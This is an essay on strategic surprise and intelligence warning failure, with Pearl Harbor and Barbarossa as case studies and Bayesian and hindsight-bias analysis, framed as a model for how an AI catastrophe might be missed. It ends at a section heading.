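# Strategic surprise and warning failure as models for missing an AI catastrophe

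## What it means to be surprised by a disaster that someone predicted

An AI catastrophe is harm on the scale of mass death or lasting loss of human control, with artificial intelligence as a main cause. Such a disaster could be one that nobody had predicted, or one that some people had predicted and others had ignored. Better forecasting helps in the first case but does little in the second, because the forecast already exists and the failure comes after it has been made.

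Scholars have asked the same question about surprise attacks for about sixty years. The CIA's *Anticipating Strategic-Level Surprise* (2013), a training aid for American intelligence analysts, dates the modern study of intelligence to 1962, when Roberta Wohlstetter published a book on the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor. It reviews more than two dozen surprises suffered by American, British, French, Israeli and Soviet services between 1939 and 2010, and assumes that clear and timely reports before such surprises will remain rare.

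A strategic surprise is a harmful event that decision-makers are unprepared for and that fundamentally changes their situation, whether or not anyone predicted it. Definitions differ on that last point. Nikki Ikani's *Beyond the binary* (2025) defines strategic surprises as significant, unforeseen events that disrupt the status quo, but her examples raise the question of who failed to foresee them. Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine surprised some governments but not others. American intelligence predicted it in detail, and the Biden administration believed the prediction, but the French and German governments did not. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the Russians invaded and had to make a long journey out by land.

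The literature commonly distinguishes signals from noise, and strategic from tactical warning. Signals are evidence of the coming event, and noise is the irrelevant or misleading evidence around them. Nothing in a report marks it as one or the other. Troop movements near a border are signal if an invasion follows and noise if the troops finish their exercise and go home. Strategic warning is notice that a kind of threat is growing, without its time, place or method. Britain had this for pandemics from at least 2010, when its national risk assessment put a major public health catastrophe in the top tier of threats. Tactical warning is specific enough about time, place or method to direct an immediate response, as when the EU's consulate in Sevastopol reported Russian troop movements in Crimea in early 2014, weeks before the annexation. Strategic warning leaves time to prepare but no obvious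 immediate action, while tactical warning often leaves little time to mobilise defences.

Nassim Taleb uses "black swan" for an extreme event that falls outside regular expectations and that people explain only afterwards. Michele Wucker uses "grey rhino" for a probable, high-impact threat that people can see but neglect. *Strategic surprise in the 21st century* (Coyne, Bassi and colleagues, 2026), a report from an Australian think tank, accepts Taleb's point about the limits of forecasting but argues that surprise most often comes from information that institutions already had but combined too slowly.

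### The warning chain

That third possibility fits neither animal, and it is easier to place if we divide warning into steps. Someone must collect evidence, interpret it and pass it on, and then someone with authority must believe it and act. A warning failure is a breakdown anywhere between the first evidence and timely protective action. Each breakdown looks different to an outsider who reads the record afterwards.

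If nobody collected the evidence, the outsider finds none, and the event looks as if it came without warning. This does happen. The CIA training aid describes evidence of sudden change as usually sparse and sometimes absent.

In a failure of interpretation, analysts have plenty of information but draw the wrong conclusion from it. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, five years before the CIA's weapons analysts had thought it possible, even though they were watching the right country and the right weapon. Such a failure may be an ordinary error on a hard question, though it looks like incompetence from outside.

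When the break comes at the third step, the outsider finds that a correct warning reached the wrong people. Ikani traces one such case through Russian interference in the 2016 American election. Dutch intelligence penetrated a Russian hacking group in 2014 and in 2015 told the US National Security Agency what it had found. The NSA told the FBI. That September, an FBI agent called the switchboard of the Democratic National Committee, whose network the hackers had entered, and the operator transferred him to the general help desk. On a later call he reached an employee who doubted that he was from the FBI and wrote a mild memo. The committee did not cooperate fully until June 2016, and in July WikiLeaks published 20,000 emails. For most of that time the warning had not reached the people who could have acted on it, so they had not ignored it.

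A warning that is heard but not believed leaves a record. Before Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the foreign ministers of Poland and Sweden repeatedly warned their EU colleagues, in the highest forum for EU foreign policy, that Russia would go further if they left Ukraine on its own. Their colleagues considered them hawks and discounted the warnings. People usually mean this kind of failure when they speak of an ignored warning, but its boundary with the third step is disputed. The CIA defines warning as notification that is convincing as well as accurate and timely, so a recipient who was not convinced can always say that no adequate warning arrived. Henry Kissinger, then secretary of state, publicly made that claim after the Arab-Israeli war of 1973.

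At the last of the five steps, leaders believe the warning but still do not act on it. By August 2016 the CIA had told the White House that Vladimir Putin had ordered Russia's operation to interfere in the US election. Officials accepted this and warned Russia, yet a Senate committee later described them as debating courses of action without truly taking one. This step looks the worst of the five in the record because the people in charge knew, but it is also the step where doing nothing can be the right decision.

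### When it is reasonable to ignore a sound indicator

Suppose an attack has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in any given week. Analysts have an indicator, say a change in the enemy's radio traffic, that appears before 90% of attacks and in only 5% of quiet weeks. This is a very good indicator by most standards, but when it appears, the chance of an attack is still only about 2%, because quiet weeks are so much more common than attacks that most appearances are false alarms.

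Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the answer. Divide the chance of an attack with the indicator by the chance of the indicator from any cause:

(0.001 × 0.9) ÷ (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.018

The indicator raises the chance of attack almost eighteenfold, but only to about 1.8%. Quiet weeks are so much more common than attacks that even the 5% of them in which the indicator appears far outnumber the real cases. Over 1,000 weeks, or roughly nineteen years, the indicator would appear about 51 times. About 50 of those would be false alarms, meaning warnings of an event that would not have happened even if nobody had acted.

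Suppose that an alert does some harm, through expense, disruption or provocation. It is worthwhile on average only if 1.8% of the loss it would avert exceeds that harm, which means the loss must be more than about 56 times the harm. A commander facing a loss of thirty times the harm would be right to do nothing every time the indicator appeared. After the attack, an inquiry would correctly find that the indicator had been present and the commander had disregarded it.

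The same calculation is also a reason not to be complacent. If the loss is a thousand times the cost of an alert, the commander should order the alert every time, even if such warnings nearly always come to nothing. When the harm is mass death, the averted loss is enormous, and the debate shifts to what an alert would cost and whether it would avert anything.

Even if the indicator appeared before every attack, the probability of an attack when it appeared would rise only from 1.8% to 2.0%. Cutting its appearances in quiet weeks from 5% to 0.5% would raise the probability to about 15%. Adding a second, independent indicator of the original quality would raise it to about 24% when both appeared, and an alert would then be worthwhile if it averted losses a little over four times its cost. Independence is hard to achieve, though, since two analysts reading the same intercept do not provide two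 independent indicators.

Real decisions are harder than this one for two reasons. First, the analysts here know all three starting numbers, which they could get only by counting past attacks and past quiet weeks. Nobody can do that for an event that has never happened. Second, the analysts can check afterwards whether each alert was right. In practice, an alert that scares off the attacker is hard to tell from a false alarm. Ikani quotes an earlier scholar's observation that "most successful warnings appear to be false alarms", so people can stop listening to a service that warns well.

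### Degrees of success

All this makes it awkward to sort warnings into successes and failures, as inquiries and much of the scholarship do. Ikani objects to the practice for two reasons. First, people apply these labels in retrospect, against a standard they rarely state. Second, if analysts saw the threat and told their leaders, and the leaders did nothing, a verdict of "intelligence failure" leads reformers to fix the intelligence agencies instead of the way leaders respond to warnings. Such a verdict can also make leaders less likely to believe the next warning. The French and German governments discounted American intelligence in 2022 partly because of its record on Iraq two decades earlier and the American surprise at the fall of Kabul only months before.

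She proposes three dimensions, each with five grades. The analytical dimension covers the first two steps of the chain, the process dimension covers passing the warning on, and the political dimension covers believing it and acting on it.

| Grade | Analytical | Process | Political |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full success | Accurate judgement of the threat | Effective delivery to decision-makers | Leaders accept the warning and consider action, with time to avert, mitigate or deter |
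| Near success | Nearly complete, minor inaccuracies | Minor delay, still in time to act | Good understanding; some doubt about the right course, but effective options remain |
| Moderate success or failure | Incomplete or partly misread | Delay or confusion narrows the options | Bias or low receptivity limits the options; some action follows |
| Significant failure | Incomplete, inaccurate or vague | Too late for the full range of options | Limited action, through bias, competing interests or unclear responsibility |
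| Complete failure | No meaningful warning in time | No effective delivery in time to act | Leaders do not understand, have no options or cannot agree; a late response or none |

The scheme reveals differences between Ikani's three cases that a single label would hide. The American handling of the 2016 interference gets full success for analysis, significant failure for process and a moderate grade for politics. The EU before Crimea gets a moderate grade for analysis, near success for process and significant failure for politics. Britain before COVID-19 gets significant failure for both analysis and politics, and complete failure for process. A case can earn full success even if the disaster still happens. Ikani counts the American warning to its own leaders about Ukraine in 2022 as a success, although the invasion went ahead.

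She also expects the dimensions to conflict. A faster channel gives analysts less time to get their assessments right, and analysts who want to persuade may simplify what they found. In 2016, the agencies wanted to keep their evidence secret, which held back a public statement of what they already knew.

The scheme is more useful as a set of questions than as a measuring instrument. The grades are one scholar's reading of 23 public records and some secondary material, and another reader could change several of them. For instance, she counts British officials' shared belief in a managed spread of the virus as a process failure, but it could as easily be an analytical one. The political grades also use inconsistent standards, since leaders earn the top grade by considering action but the lower grades depend on how much action they took. Finally, the harm occurred in all three cases. Without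 cases where the warning proved false or prevented the harm, nobody can say how often a warning of a given quality deserves to be believed.

### Hindsight bias

Anyone who judges where a chain of warning broke already knows the outcome, and so can be subject to hindsight bias, the tendency to see a past event as having been more predictable than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff tested for this bias in experiments he published in 1975, in a paper that a medical journal later reprinted as Fischhoff (2003), *Hindsight ≠ foresight*.

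In the first experiment, Israeli students read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Each of four other groups also read a sentence reporting a different outcome as fact, so three of the four received a false report. In all 24 comparisons across events and sets of students, those who had read that an outcome occurred rated it more likely than those who had not, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Among the English-speaking students who read about the Gurkha war, those without a report put the probability of a British victory at 33.8%, while those who read that the British had won put it at 57.2%. The effect was strongest for the outcomes that had seemed least likely beforehand.

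The reports also changed which facts students considered relevant. The passage included the statement that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who believed that the British had won rated its relevance at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.11 for those who believed that the Gurkhas had won and 4.28 for those without a report.

Some of this could be honest learning, since the result of a war tells a reader something about the two armies. In his next experiment, Fischhoff told 80 students the outcome and asked them to answer as they would have if they had not known it. They still rated the reported outcome as more likely than students who had not been told it did, in 13 of 16 comparisons and by 9.2 points on average. He then asked 94 students to guess the answers of other students who had not known the outcome, which is close to what a commission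 of inquiry does. Those who knew the outcome attributed too much foresight to the others in 14 of 16 comparisons, by 8.7 points.

Hindsight bias seems well established across the whole body of research, but its size in any one setting is uncertain. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) pooled 95 studies and found a moderate average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. Direct replications of the 1975 student experiments have had mixed results. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications, lists one success, with 890 participants and an effect of 0.60, and two failures. One of the failures, *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025), repeated the second experiment with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, with a pooled effect of only 0.12.

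*Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), a retrospective on the original paper, finds that warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect, but suggests that it may help to have them reconstruct what they could see at the time. An experiment in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* is consistent with this. Participants gave the actual outcome a probability of 58.85% under hindsight instructions, then 49.22% when instructed to judge in foresight.

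In a disaster inquiry, this kind of reconstruction means reading everything officials received in the weeks before, including the reports that led nowhere, and counting how often the same indicator had appeared without an attack. Wohlstetter had reviewed the signals and noise before Pearl Harbor this way, and Fischhoff writes in *Hindsight bias* that her book strongly influenced the dissertation his experiments came from.

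## Pearl Harbor, 1941: signals lost among other signals

On the morning of 7 December 1941, aircraft from six Japanese carriers attacked the American Pacific Fleet at its base in Pearl Harbor, on the Hawaiian island of Oahu, and brought the United States into the Second World War. The attack killed more than 2,400 people, according to the National WWII Museum's *US Intelligence Failures at Pearl Harbor*. Frank Knox told Franklin Roosevelt in the U.S. Navy's *Report by the Secretary of the Navy to the President* that it had completely surprised both the army and the navy, and that neither had been ready for an air attack.

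American commanders in Hawaii had already considered such an attack. On 31 March 1941, Major General Frederick Martin, who commanded the army's aircraft there, and Rear Admiral Patrick Bellinger, who commanded the navy's patrol planes, signed the U.S. Army and Navy's *Joint estimate covering Joint Army and Navy air action* (1941). They noted that Japan had never declared war before starting hostilities, and that a fast raiding force might reach Hawaiian waters without any warning from American intelligence. They thought the most likely and dangerous attack on Oahu would come from the air, probably from carriers less than 300 miles away. They also thought a dawn attack would have a good chance of complete surprise "in spite of any patrols we might be using", and that American fighters might be slow to take off.

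Martin and Bellinger also explained why they could not always guard against this. The best protection was to fly daily patrols as far out to sea as possible in every direction. They had enough aircraft and crews to do so for only a very short time, so they ruled the patrols out unless other intelligence showed that a raid was probable "within rather narrow time limits". Keeping aircraft at high readiness would wear out the crews and cut into training. Hawaii's army headquarters sent the estimate to Washington in April, according to the U.S. Congress' *Index of Exhibits*. Both headquarters therefore had an unusually full strategic warning, which included the defenders' written statement that they would also need a tactical one.

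### Who held which evidence

According to a CIA digest (1946) of the later congressional inquiry, the best American source on Japanese plans was Magic, the cover name for decoded messages between Tokyo and its diplomats. To protect the secret, the army and navy showed the decrypts only to the president, a few cabinet members and some senior officers in Washington. Neither Admiral Husband Kimmel, commander of the Pacific Fleet, nor Lieutenant General Walter Short, the army commander in Hawaii, received the decrypts that autumn.

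Officials who read the Magic decrypts knew that Tokyo had set a deadline. American Heritage's *Pearl Harbor* recounts that Tokyo told its envoys in Washington to win American acceptance of a final proposal by 25 November. Tokyo then extended the deadline to the 29th, after which events would take their own course, but the decrypts did not reveal what those events would be.

They also included a message of 24 September in which Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to divide Pearl Harbor into five areas and report which warships lay in each, and whether any were moored side by side. Army translators finished translating it on 9 October. Officers in Washington had seen Japanese requests for ship movements in many other ports, and they could think of several ordinary reasons for the grid: to shorten cables, to help saboteurs, or to check how fast the fleet could put to sea. The grid looked like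 a bombing map only after the attack, and nobody had sent the message to Kimmel or Short.

On 27 November, the Navy Department sent Kimmel a dispatch that began "This dispatch is to be considered a war warning". The text, in *Pearl Harbor Warnings* from OLLI at George Mason University, predicts an aggressive move within days and lists the Philippines, Thailand, the Kra Peninsula or possibly Borneo, but not Hawaii, as the likely targets of a Japanese landing. The same day, the army told Short that hostile action was possible at any moment and that he should carry out reconnaissance, but without alarming civilians, and that Japan should commit the first overt act.

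Short chose the lowest of his three levels of alert, which was against sabotage. His men parked their aircraft close together in the open so that sentries could watch them, which made them easy targets for Japanese pilots ten days later. He reported to Washington that he had alerted his command to prevent sabotage, and nobody there told him that the War Department wanted more. Kimmel assumed that the army was on full alert, while Short assumed that the navy was flying long-range patrols. The army relieved Short less than two weeks after the attack. All World Wars' *Lieutenant General Walter C. Short* discusses whether the War Department's guidance had been adequate, which is a fair question because the dispatch could be read in two ways.

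On the evening of 6 December, codebreakers in Washington finished decoding the first thirteen parts of Tokyo's reply to the latest American proposals. By the next morning they had the fourteenth, which broke off the negotiations, and an order to deliver the full reply at one o'clock that afternoon. A naval officer worked out that this would be 7.30 a.m. in Hawaii. It would also be the middle of the night in Malaya, where the Americans expected a landing and where the Japanese did land. General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, saw the order late in the morning and wrote a warning to the Pacific commands, admitting that he did not know what the hour meant. The army's radio link to Hawaii was out, so his signal officers used a commercial telegraph company. A messenger was still carrying the telegram through Honolulu when the attack began.

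Hawaii had two warnings of its own that morning. At about 6.45 the destroyer *Ward* attacked a small submarine off the harbour entrance. The report took most of an hour to reach Kimmel, who waited for confirmation because his ships had made many false submarine contacts. Shortly after seven, soldiers at a radar station on the north coast detected many aircraft approaching. The lieutenant on duty at the information centre took them for American bombers due from the mainland and told the men not to worry. The first bombs fell shortly before eight.

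### Wohlstetter's explanation

With so many clues in the record, many Americans concluded that someone had been criminally negligent or that Roosevelt had let the attack happen. Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, rejected both ideas. In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), she argued that the signals look clear only in hindsight. The book nearly went unpublished. According to RAND's *Roberta Wohlstetter* (2019), the Pentagon first deemed it classified, so she could not even read her own research.

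Wohlstetter's explanation begins with competition among signals. History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter* lists other intelligence that pointed to Siberia, the Panama Canal or the Philippines. Much of this competing intelligence was accurate. Japan attacked Malaya and the Philippines within hours of Pearl Harbor, so the officers who had predicted a move south were right. This makes the case harder than the usual picture of a true report buried under false ones, because an analyst who discarded every false report would still have been watching the wrong place.

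Earlier alarms had also dulled the response. In June 1940, Washington put the army in Hawaii on full alert against a raid from across the Pacific. The troops stood ready for weeks, but no attack came. In October 1941, the navy told Kimmel that war between Japan and the Soviet Union was a strong possibility, but that war did not break out either. By the time he read a dispatch containing the words "war warning", he had seen several roughly similar messages.

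Most of the items had more than one sensible reading. Radio silence from the Japanese carriers, for example, could mean that they were in port or on their way to attack. American listening posts lost track of the carriers in late November. This had happened before, when the ships were in home waters and did not need long-range radio, and on 1 December the Office of Naval Intelligence concluded that the carriers were at home. They were actually crossing the North Pacific under orders not to transmit. The U.S. Naval Institute's *How Japanese Did It* (2009) credits the undetected approach to careful Japanese preparation, including deception and radio measures.

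Officers interpreted ambiguous reports according to what they already expected. They expected Japan to go south, towards the oil and rubber of Southeast Asia, and had trouble believing that it would start a war with the United States that it could not win. Reports consistent with a southern move strengthened this expectation, and officers could put off examining those that were not. The evidence was also scattered among several agencies. Secrecy rules and routine delays hindered sharing, and nobody at the centre had put the evidence together.

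SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018) quotes her conclusion that "no magic, in code or otherwise, will provide certainty" and that plans must work without it. It also reprints much of the book's foreword, in which the economist Thomas Schelling wrote that he thought the strategic analysis was more at fault than the warning. The government was highly expectant in late 1941, but it expected the wrong thing. He called the danger a "poverty of expectations", a routine obsession with a few dangers that are familiar rather than likely. The error sustains itself because planners find a contingency they have not studied strange, assume it is improbable, and so see no need to study it. Schelling added that Washington had stationed the fleet in Hawaii to deter Japan, and that this made it a superb target.

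Too much evidence and too few expectations are different faults with different remedies. Someone with too many reports needs help sorting them, while someone with too short a list of dangers needs a longer one. Martin and Bellinger complicate Schelling's account because they had studied exactly the contingency he describes as unfamiliar. The expectation existed in Hawaii in March and in a Washington file from April, but the list of targets that the Navy Department sent out in November omitted Hawaii. The poverty of expectations that Schelling describes was in what the drafters of that warning had in mind that week.

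Northridge, in *Pearl Harbor: Estimating Then and Now*, an article for American intelligence officers, blames the surprise on a false stereotype of the Japanese. Americans thought the Japanese were imitators with shoddy industry and eyesight too poor for flying, although foreign observers of the war in China had seen their armies and aircraft perform well. Northridge recalls a military assessment from about the time of the attack that considered whether Japanese cruisers might raid ships off Panama but never mentioned surface ships approaching Hawaii. He also recalls a professor with no access to secrets who told an audience on 5 December that Japan would probably attack that weekend and would raid Hawaii to protect its main assault on the Philippines. The professor's prediction is weak evidence that the attack was foreseeable, since nobody counted the similar predictions that proved wrong.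 But contempt for Japanese pilots helps explain why a raid that two senior officers thought feasible seemed fanciful to others.

### Whether there was a signal to find

David Kahn, a historian of codebreaking, disputed the assumption behind all of these explanations, that the evidence was there to read. He argued in *The intelligence failure of Pearl Harbor* (1991) that the decrypts contained no signal of this attack. Tokyo had not told its diplomats about the plan, so American codebreakers could read every message to the embassy in Washington without learning of it. Orders to the carriers went through the Japanese navy, and the Americans could not yet read its main code, JN-25, to any useful extent. Collection had also long been slow. The Naval History and Heritage Command finds no indication that packages of Japanese messages intercepted in the Pacific during the 1930s were opened before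 they reached Washington, even when they had crossed the ocean by air.

Levite (1987), in *Intelligence and Strategic Surprise*, compared Pearl Harbor with the Battle of Midway six months later. After Pearl Harbor, the navy's codebreaking unit in Hawaii redoubled its work on JN-25. By spring 1942 it could read only a small part of the traffic, but according to Station HYPO's *The Battle of Midway* (2025), that was enough for daily assessments of Japanese intentions. The messages pointed to a large operation against a place with the grid reference "AF". Analysts reconstructed the Japanese map grid and took AF to be Midway, an American-held atoll northwest of Hawaii. To check, the Americans had the Midway garrison send an unencrypted radio message saying that its water plant had broken down. The Japanese soon reported that AF was short of water. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who had taken over from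 Kimmel, sent his carriers to wait for the Japanese fleet, and his pilots sank four Japanese carriers.

The same navy avoided surprise within months, once it had better evidence. If Levite is right, warning failed in 1941 mainly at the first step, collection, because collectors did not get what analysts needed, and sorting signals from noise more skillfully would have made little difference.

More had changed between Pearl Harbor and Midway than the quality of the evidence. The two countries were at war by June 1942, so Nimitz had good reason to expect an attack and no reason to worry about provoking one, whereas Short had orders to let Japan strike first. American officers also still had competing interpretations of the evidence before Midway, which is why they needed the trick with the water plant. That trick is perhaps the most instructive part of the episode, because it let them provoke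 an unambiguous signal instead of waiting for one. They could not have done this in November 1941, when they were unable to read the Japanese naval code.

Dahl's *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* considers both changes. He finds that success depends on precise tactical intelligence and leaders who are willing to listen to it, and he gives less weight to imagination and connecting scattered clues. Readers disagree about how he divides the blame. According to Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of the book, he rejects the idea that enough intelligence was available before Pearl Harbor. According to another review in the same journal, he concludes that information was available, analysed and presented in both cases. Two battles cannot settle how to divide the blame, because the evidence and the willingness to listen improved together.

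The dispute is easier to judge if one separates whether Japan would attack soon from where it would attack. The Americans had strong evidence that an attack was coming soon, and most officials drew the right conclusion, but they had very little evidence about where. The deadline, the end of negotiations and the one o'clock delivery were about as likely before an attack on Malaya alone as before one that included Hawaii, so they could not help anyone choose between the two. The harbour grid is the hardest evidence for Kahn to explain, because a government that plans to bomb ships has a special reason to ask which of them are side by side. But the grid was more than two months old by the time of the attack and gave no date. Kahn and Levite seem to have the stronger argument about the weeks before the attack. Wohlstetter's account fits the final morning better, when the submarine and the aircraft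 near Oahu were real signals but easy to mistake for something ordinary.

In *The Primary Purpose of National Estimating*, Harold Ford (1991), a veteran of American intelligence, tried to imagine the estimate that someone who had pooled all the available information would have written on 4 December 1941. His invented estimate draws on Martin and Bellinger. Although Ford wrote with hindsight, the estimate's opening judgement is that Japan will attack British and Dutch territory in Southeast Asia.

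Dahl wants governments to collect more precise intelligence and build closer relations between intelligence officials and policymakers. Wohlstetter thought that such precision would often be missing and that governments should prepare graded responses to uncertain evidence. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple, 2024) supports her view and uses Pearl Harbor to argue against plans that depend on certainty. The plan for patrols over Oahu was one of these, because the patrols were to begin only after intelligence had narrowed down the date of an attack.

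### A Bayesian reconstruction

In *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018), Blum and Paté-Cornell asked whether an analyst with the evidence of the time should have raised an alarm anyway. They put themselves in the position of the navy's war planners on 27 November and estimated, at twelve-hour intervals, where the Japanese carriers were and where they were going.

They began with six possible targets and assigned each a probability from their reading of official papers. They then revised the probabilities to reflect two developments in late November, the breakdown in diplomacy and a report that two Japanese task forces were gathering.

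| Target of the carriers | Before the two developments | After |
|---|---|---|
| Manila Bay, Philippines | 55.3% | 85.5% |
| Oahu | 6.2% | 9.5% |
| Borneo | 3.9% | 2.0% |
| Thailand | 17.6% | 1.6% |
| Singapore and Kra | 2.5% | 1.2% |
| Kurile Islands | 14.5% | 0.1% |

On these figures, the planners should have been about 95% sure that the carriers would strike American forces, but their analysts kept naming Thailand, Malaya and the Dutch East Indies as likely targets.

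Blum and Paté-Cornell then modelled the fleet's movements on a map of the Pacific divided into triangles, each 648 nautical miles on a side. In their model, the carriers started near Sasebo in southern Japan, where naval intelligence believed they were, and tended to move towards their target. Each period of radio silence changed the odds. They gave silence a probability of 0.8 if the carriers were in home waters or far out in the ocean, 0.5 if they were close to one of the targets, and 0.2 if they were near China or Japan's island bases in the central Pacific. As the silence continued, an imminent attack on Manila became less likely and one on Oahu slowly became more likely, but on 6 December the probability of an attack on Oahu within seven days was still only 2.5%.

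In the model, the best choice is nevertheless to issue an alert for Oahu on 2 December. Blum and Paté-Cornell set the loss from an unwarned attack at 1 and the loss from an alert at 0.00001, so, timing aside, an alert is worthwhile whenever the chance of attack exceeds 1 in 100,000. They estimated that on 5 December the chance of an attack within four days was half a percent, 500 times that threshold. They also assumed that the fleet needed two days' notice and that waiting had some benefit, so the alert does not come at once.

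A half-percent chance of attack would not justify sending the fleet to sea if the harm from doing so were a hundredth of the loss expected in an attack. Kimmel had real harms to consider, especially to training, and Blum and Paté-Cornell found no document from which to estimate them. They say their estimates rest on their own sense of history and strongly affect the date of the alert. They also assume that a timely alert would have prevented the whole loss, which is generous. The navy later raised and repaired several battleships that had sunk in the shallow harbour, which would have been impossible in deep water.

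Blum and Paté-Cornell argue that the radio silence carried considerable information, but it seems to have had little effect on the date of the alert. With each silent period that passed, the best time for an Oahu alert came one period closer, so the date did not change. Sailing times and assumed costs had largely fixed it on 27 November. The model also had the carriers starting from Sasebo, when they had gathered far to the northeast in the Kuriles and had already left. Blum and Paté-Cornell acknowledge that a model of this kind gives an analyst no way to detect mistaken input probabilities.

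The exercise does show, more narrowly, that a warning depends on how the analyst ranks the targets. An analyst who reported only the most likely target would have named Manila. One who multiplied each probability by the size of the loss might have warned about Oahu while still thinking an attack there improbable, but only if Oahu was on the list of possible targets. The army's study of July 1941, from which Blum and Paté-Cornell took the other five targets, did not mention Hawaii. They added Oahu because some planners had used the word "unpredictable" as a euphemism for an attack on the Pacific Fleet. If they had kept to the army's list, the probability of an attack on Oahu would have started at zero, and under Bayes' rule no evidence can raise a probability of zero.

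## Barbarossa, 1941: warnings that reached the top and were disbelieved

Moscow already knew that Germany might invade. Hitler had written in the 1920s of conquering land in the east. He and Stalin signed a non-aggression pact in August 1939, but German divisions began moving towards the new Soviet border the following summer. On 22 June 1941, some three million men attacked along a front of nearly 2,000 miles in Operation Barbarossa. Mallinson (2021) considers the completeness of the surprise the most extraordinary thing about the invasion. According to *The World Will Hold Its Breath*, the Germans took every bridge on the border rivers from the Baltic to the eastern Carpathians within hours, captured Soviet troops in their barracks and destroyed Soviet aircraft on the ground.

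### What Stalin received

The historian Barton Whaley's book *Codeword BARBAROSSA* (1973) lists 84 separate reports that he believed had reached Soviet intelligence, according to a review by Stine (1974). In *What Stalin Knew*, a review of a later book by the retired CIA officer David Murphy, Steury (2006) mentions a count of 87 and says they reached Stalin himself. The Russian historian Arsen Martirosyan, cited by History News Network, claims that Soviet intelligence named the date exactly or almost exactly 47 times in the last ten days before the invasion. These totals measure different things, and a report that reached an intelligence service may have gone no further. They also leave out the reports that pointed to other conclusions.

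Many of the warnings came from Soviet officers abroad. General Vasily Tupikov, the military attaché in Berlin, confirmed that large numbers of German troops were moving from west to east, according to the Washington Examiner's *Stalin's Blindness*. On 26 March 1941 the Soviet military mission in Bucharest reported that the Romanian general staff expected Germany to attack Ukraine in two or three months. On 17 April an officer in Prague reported that the attack would come in the second half of June. According to Gateway to Russia's *Did Stalin know Germany was going to attack the USSR?*, his source was a senior German officer working under cover as chief engineer at the Škoda factories.

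Richard Sorge, a German communist who spied for the Soviet Union in Tokyo, had befriended the German ambassador there. According to Global Village Space, he reported on 19 May that Germany would concentrate nine armies, or 150 divisions, against the Soviet Union. Accounts of the dates he gave for the invasion are less reliable, and his information was not always accurate. On 17 June Pavel Fitin, who ran foreign intelligence for the Soviet security service, reported that Germany had finished its preparations and might strike at any time. *Tuesday June 17 1941 Spy Stuff* says his source was inside Hermann Göring's air ministry. Stalin wrote an obscene note on the report, calling the source a "disinformer".

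Foreign governments warned Stalin too. In April Winston Churchill sent him a personal message through Stafford Cripps, the British ambassador in Moscow. Churchill told him that the Germans had ordered armoured divisions from Romania to southern Poland once they thought Yugoslavia was secure, and had cancelled the order after a coup in Belgrade. In the message's opening, which Weapons and Warfare quotes, Churchill attributed this news to "a trusted agent", though the British had got it by breaking German codes. He never wrote that Germany would attack, and left Stalin to infer it.

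There was more evidence at the border. German aircraft flew reconnaissance missions deep into Soviet territory, and German soldiers crossed the frontier to gather intelligence. Steury writes that the Soviets allowed this to show that they had no plans to attack. On 21 June a German soldier, Alfred Liskov, deserted and told the Soviet army that the invasion was hours away. According to BooksDirect's *Codeword Barbarossa*, Moscow sent its border troops an alert around midnight, too late to help them.

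### How he explained the warnings

Stalin was sure that Hitler would not turn east until he had dealt with Britain. This was a sensible belief, because Germany had fought on two fronts in the First World War and lost. Britain also had an obvious reason to lie, since in the spring of 1941 it had no great power fighting beside it and had much to gain from a war between Germany and the Soviet Union. Stalin therefore took British warnings as attempts to start that war. The military historian David Glantz, whose analysis Weapons and Warfare summarises, considers this one of several plausible reasons for rejecting them.

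Stalin could apply the same suspicion to his own agents, who might have picked up British or German rumours. Some warnings were suspicious anyway. Count Schulenburg, the German ambassador in Moscow, gave one that Steury calls bizarre, since ambassadors do not normally warn their hosts that their own government is about to invade.

Several predicted dates had also passed without an attack, which made sources who gave later dates less credible (repeated false alarms mattered still more in Israel in 1973). Some of those predictions had been right when the agents sent them. Hitler had ordered preparations to be complete by 15 May and later postponed the attack, so an agent who accurately reported the first plan looked unreliable by June.

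The troops on the border were harder to dismiss, because London could not have invented them. Historians generally hold that Stalin expected Hitler to mass his army, issue an ultimatum demanding grain, oil or territory, and then negotiate, which would leave time to concede or mobilise. On this reading, a larger German army meant a larger demand. Germany's attack on Yugoslavia in April should have shaken him, because it came ten days after the coup there and without any prior demands. Global Village Space attributes to Sorge a message saying that Barbarossa would also begin without an ultimatum.

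Stalin's intelligence chiefs did little to challenge this. In July 1940 he dismissed Ivan Proskurov, the head of military intelligence, who had insisted on telling him the truth. Proskurov's successor, Filipp Golikov, wrote off warnings of an invasion as British or German disinformation, according to HistoryNet. Gorodetsky (1989), in *Stalin und Hitlers Angriff auf die Sowjetunion*, agrees that Golikov tended to suppress what contradicted Stalin, but credits him with passing on decisive information on 20 March and 5 May 1941 and stressing its importance.

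The report of 20 March fits both descriptions. Georgy Zhukov, then chief of the general staff, reproduced parts of it in his memoirs. Golikov described to Stalin a German plan for three army groups to advance towards Leningrad, Moscow and Kiev, which was close to the real one. But he concluded, in line with Stalin's own opinion, that documents predicting war that spring were disinformation from British, or perhaps even German, intelligence.

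Fear helps explain such conclusions, though people sometimes overstate the evidence for it. Stalin did not have Proskurov shot until October 1941, so the execution cannot have frightened anyone before the invasion. Proskurov's dismissal could have, and so could the purges of the late 1930s, in which Stalin had many of his senior officers killed. Golikov prospered. Fitin, whose agents reported the German plans right up to the attack, kept his post throughout the war and fell into disgrace only afterwards, but an officer under Stalin had little reason to expect that he would survive reporting bad news.

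### Whaley's theory of deception

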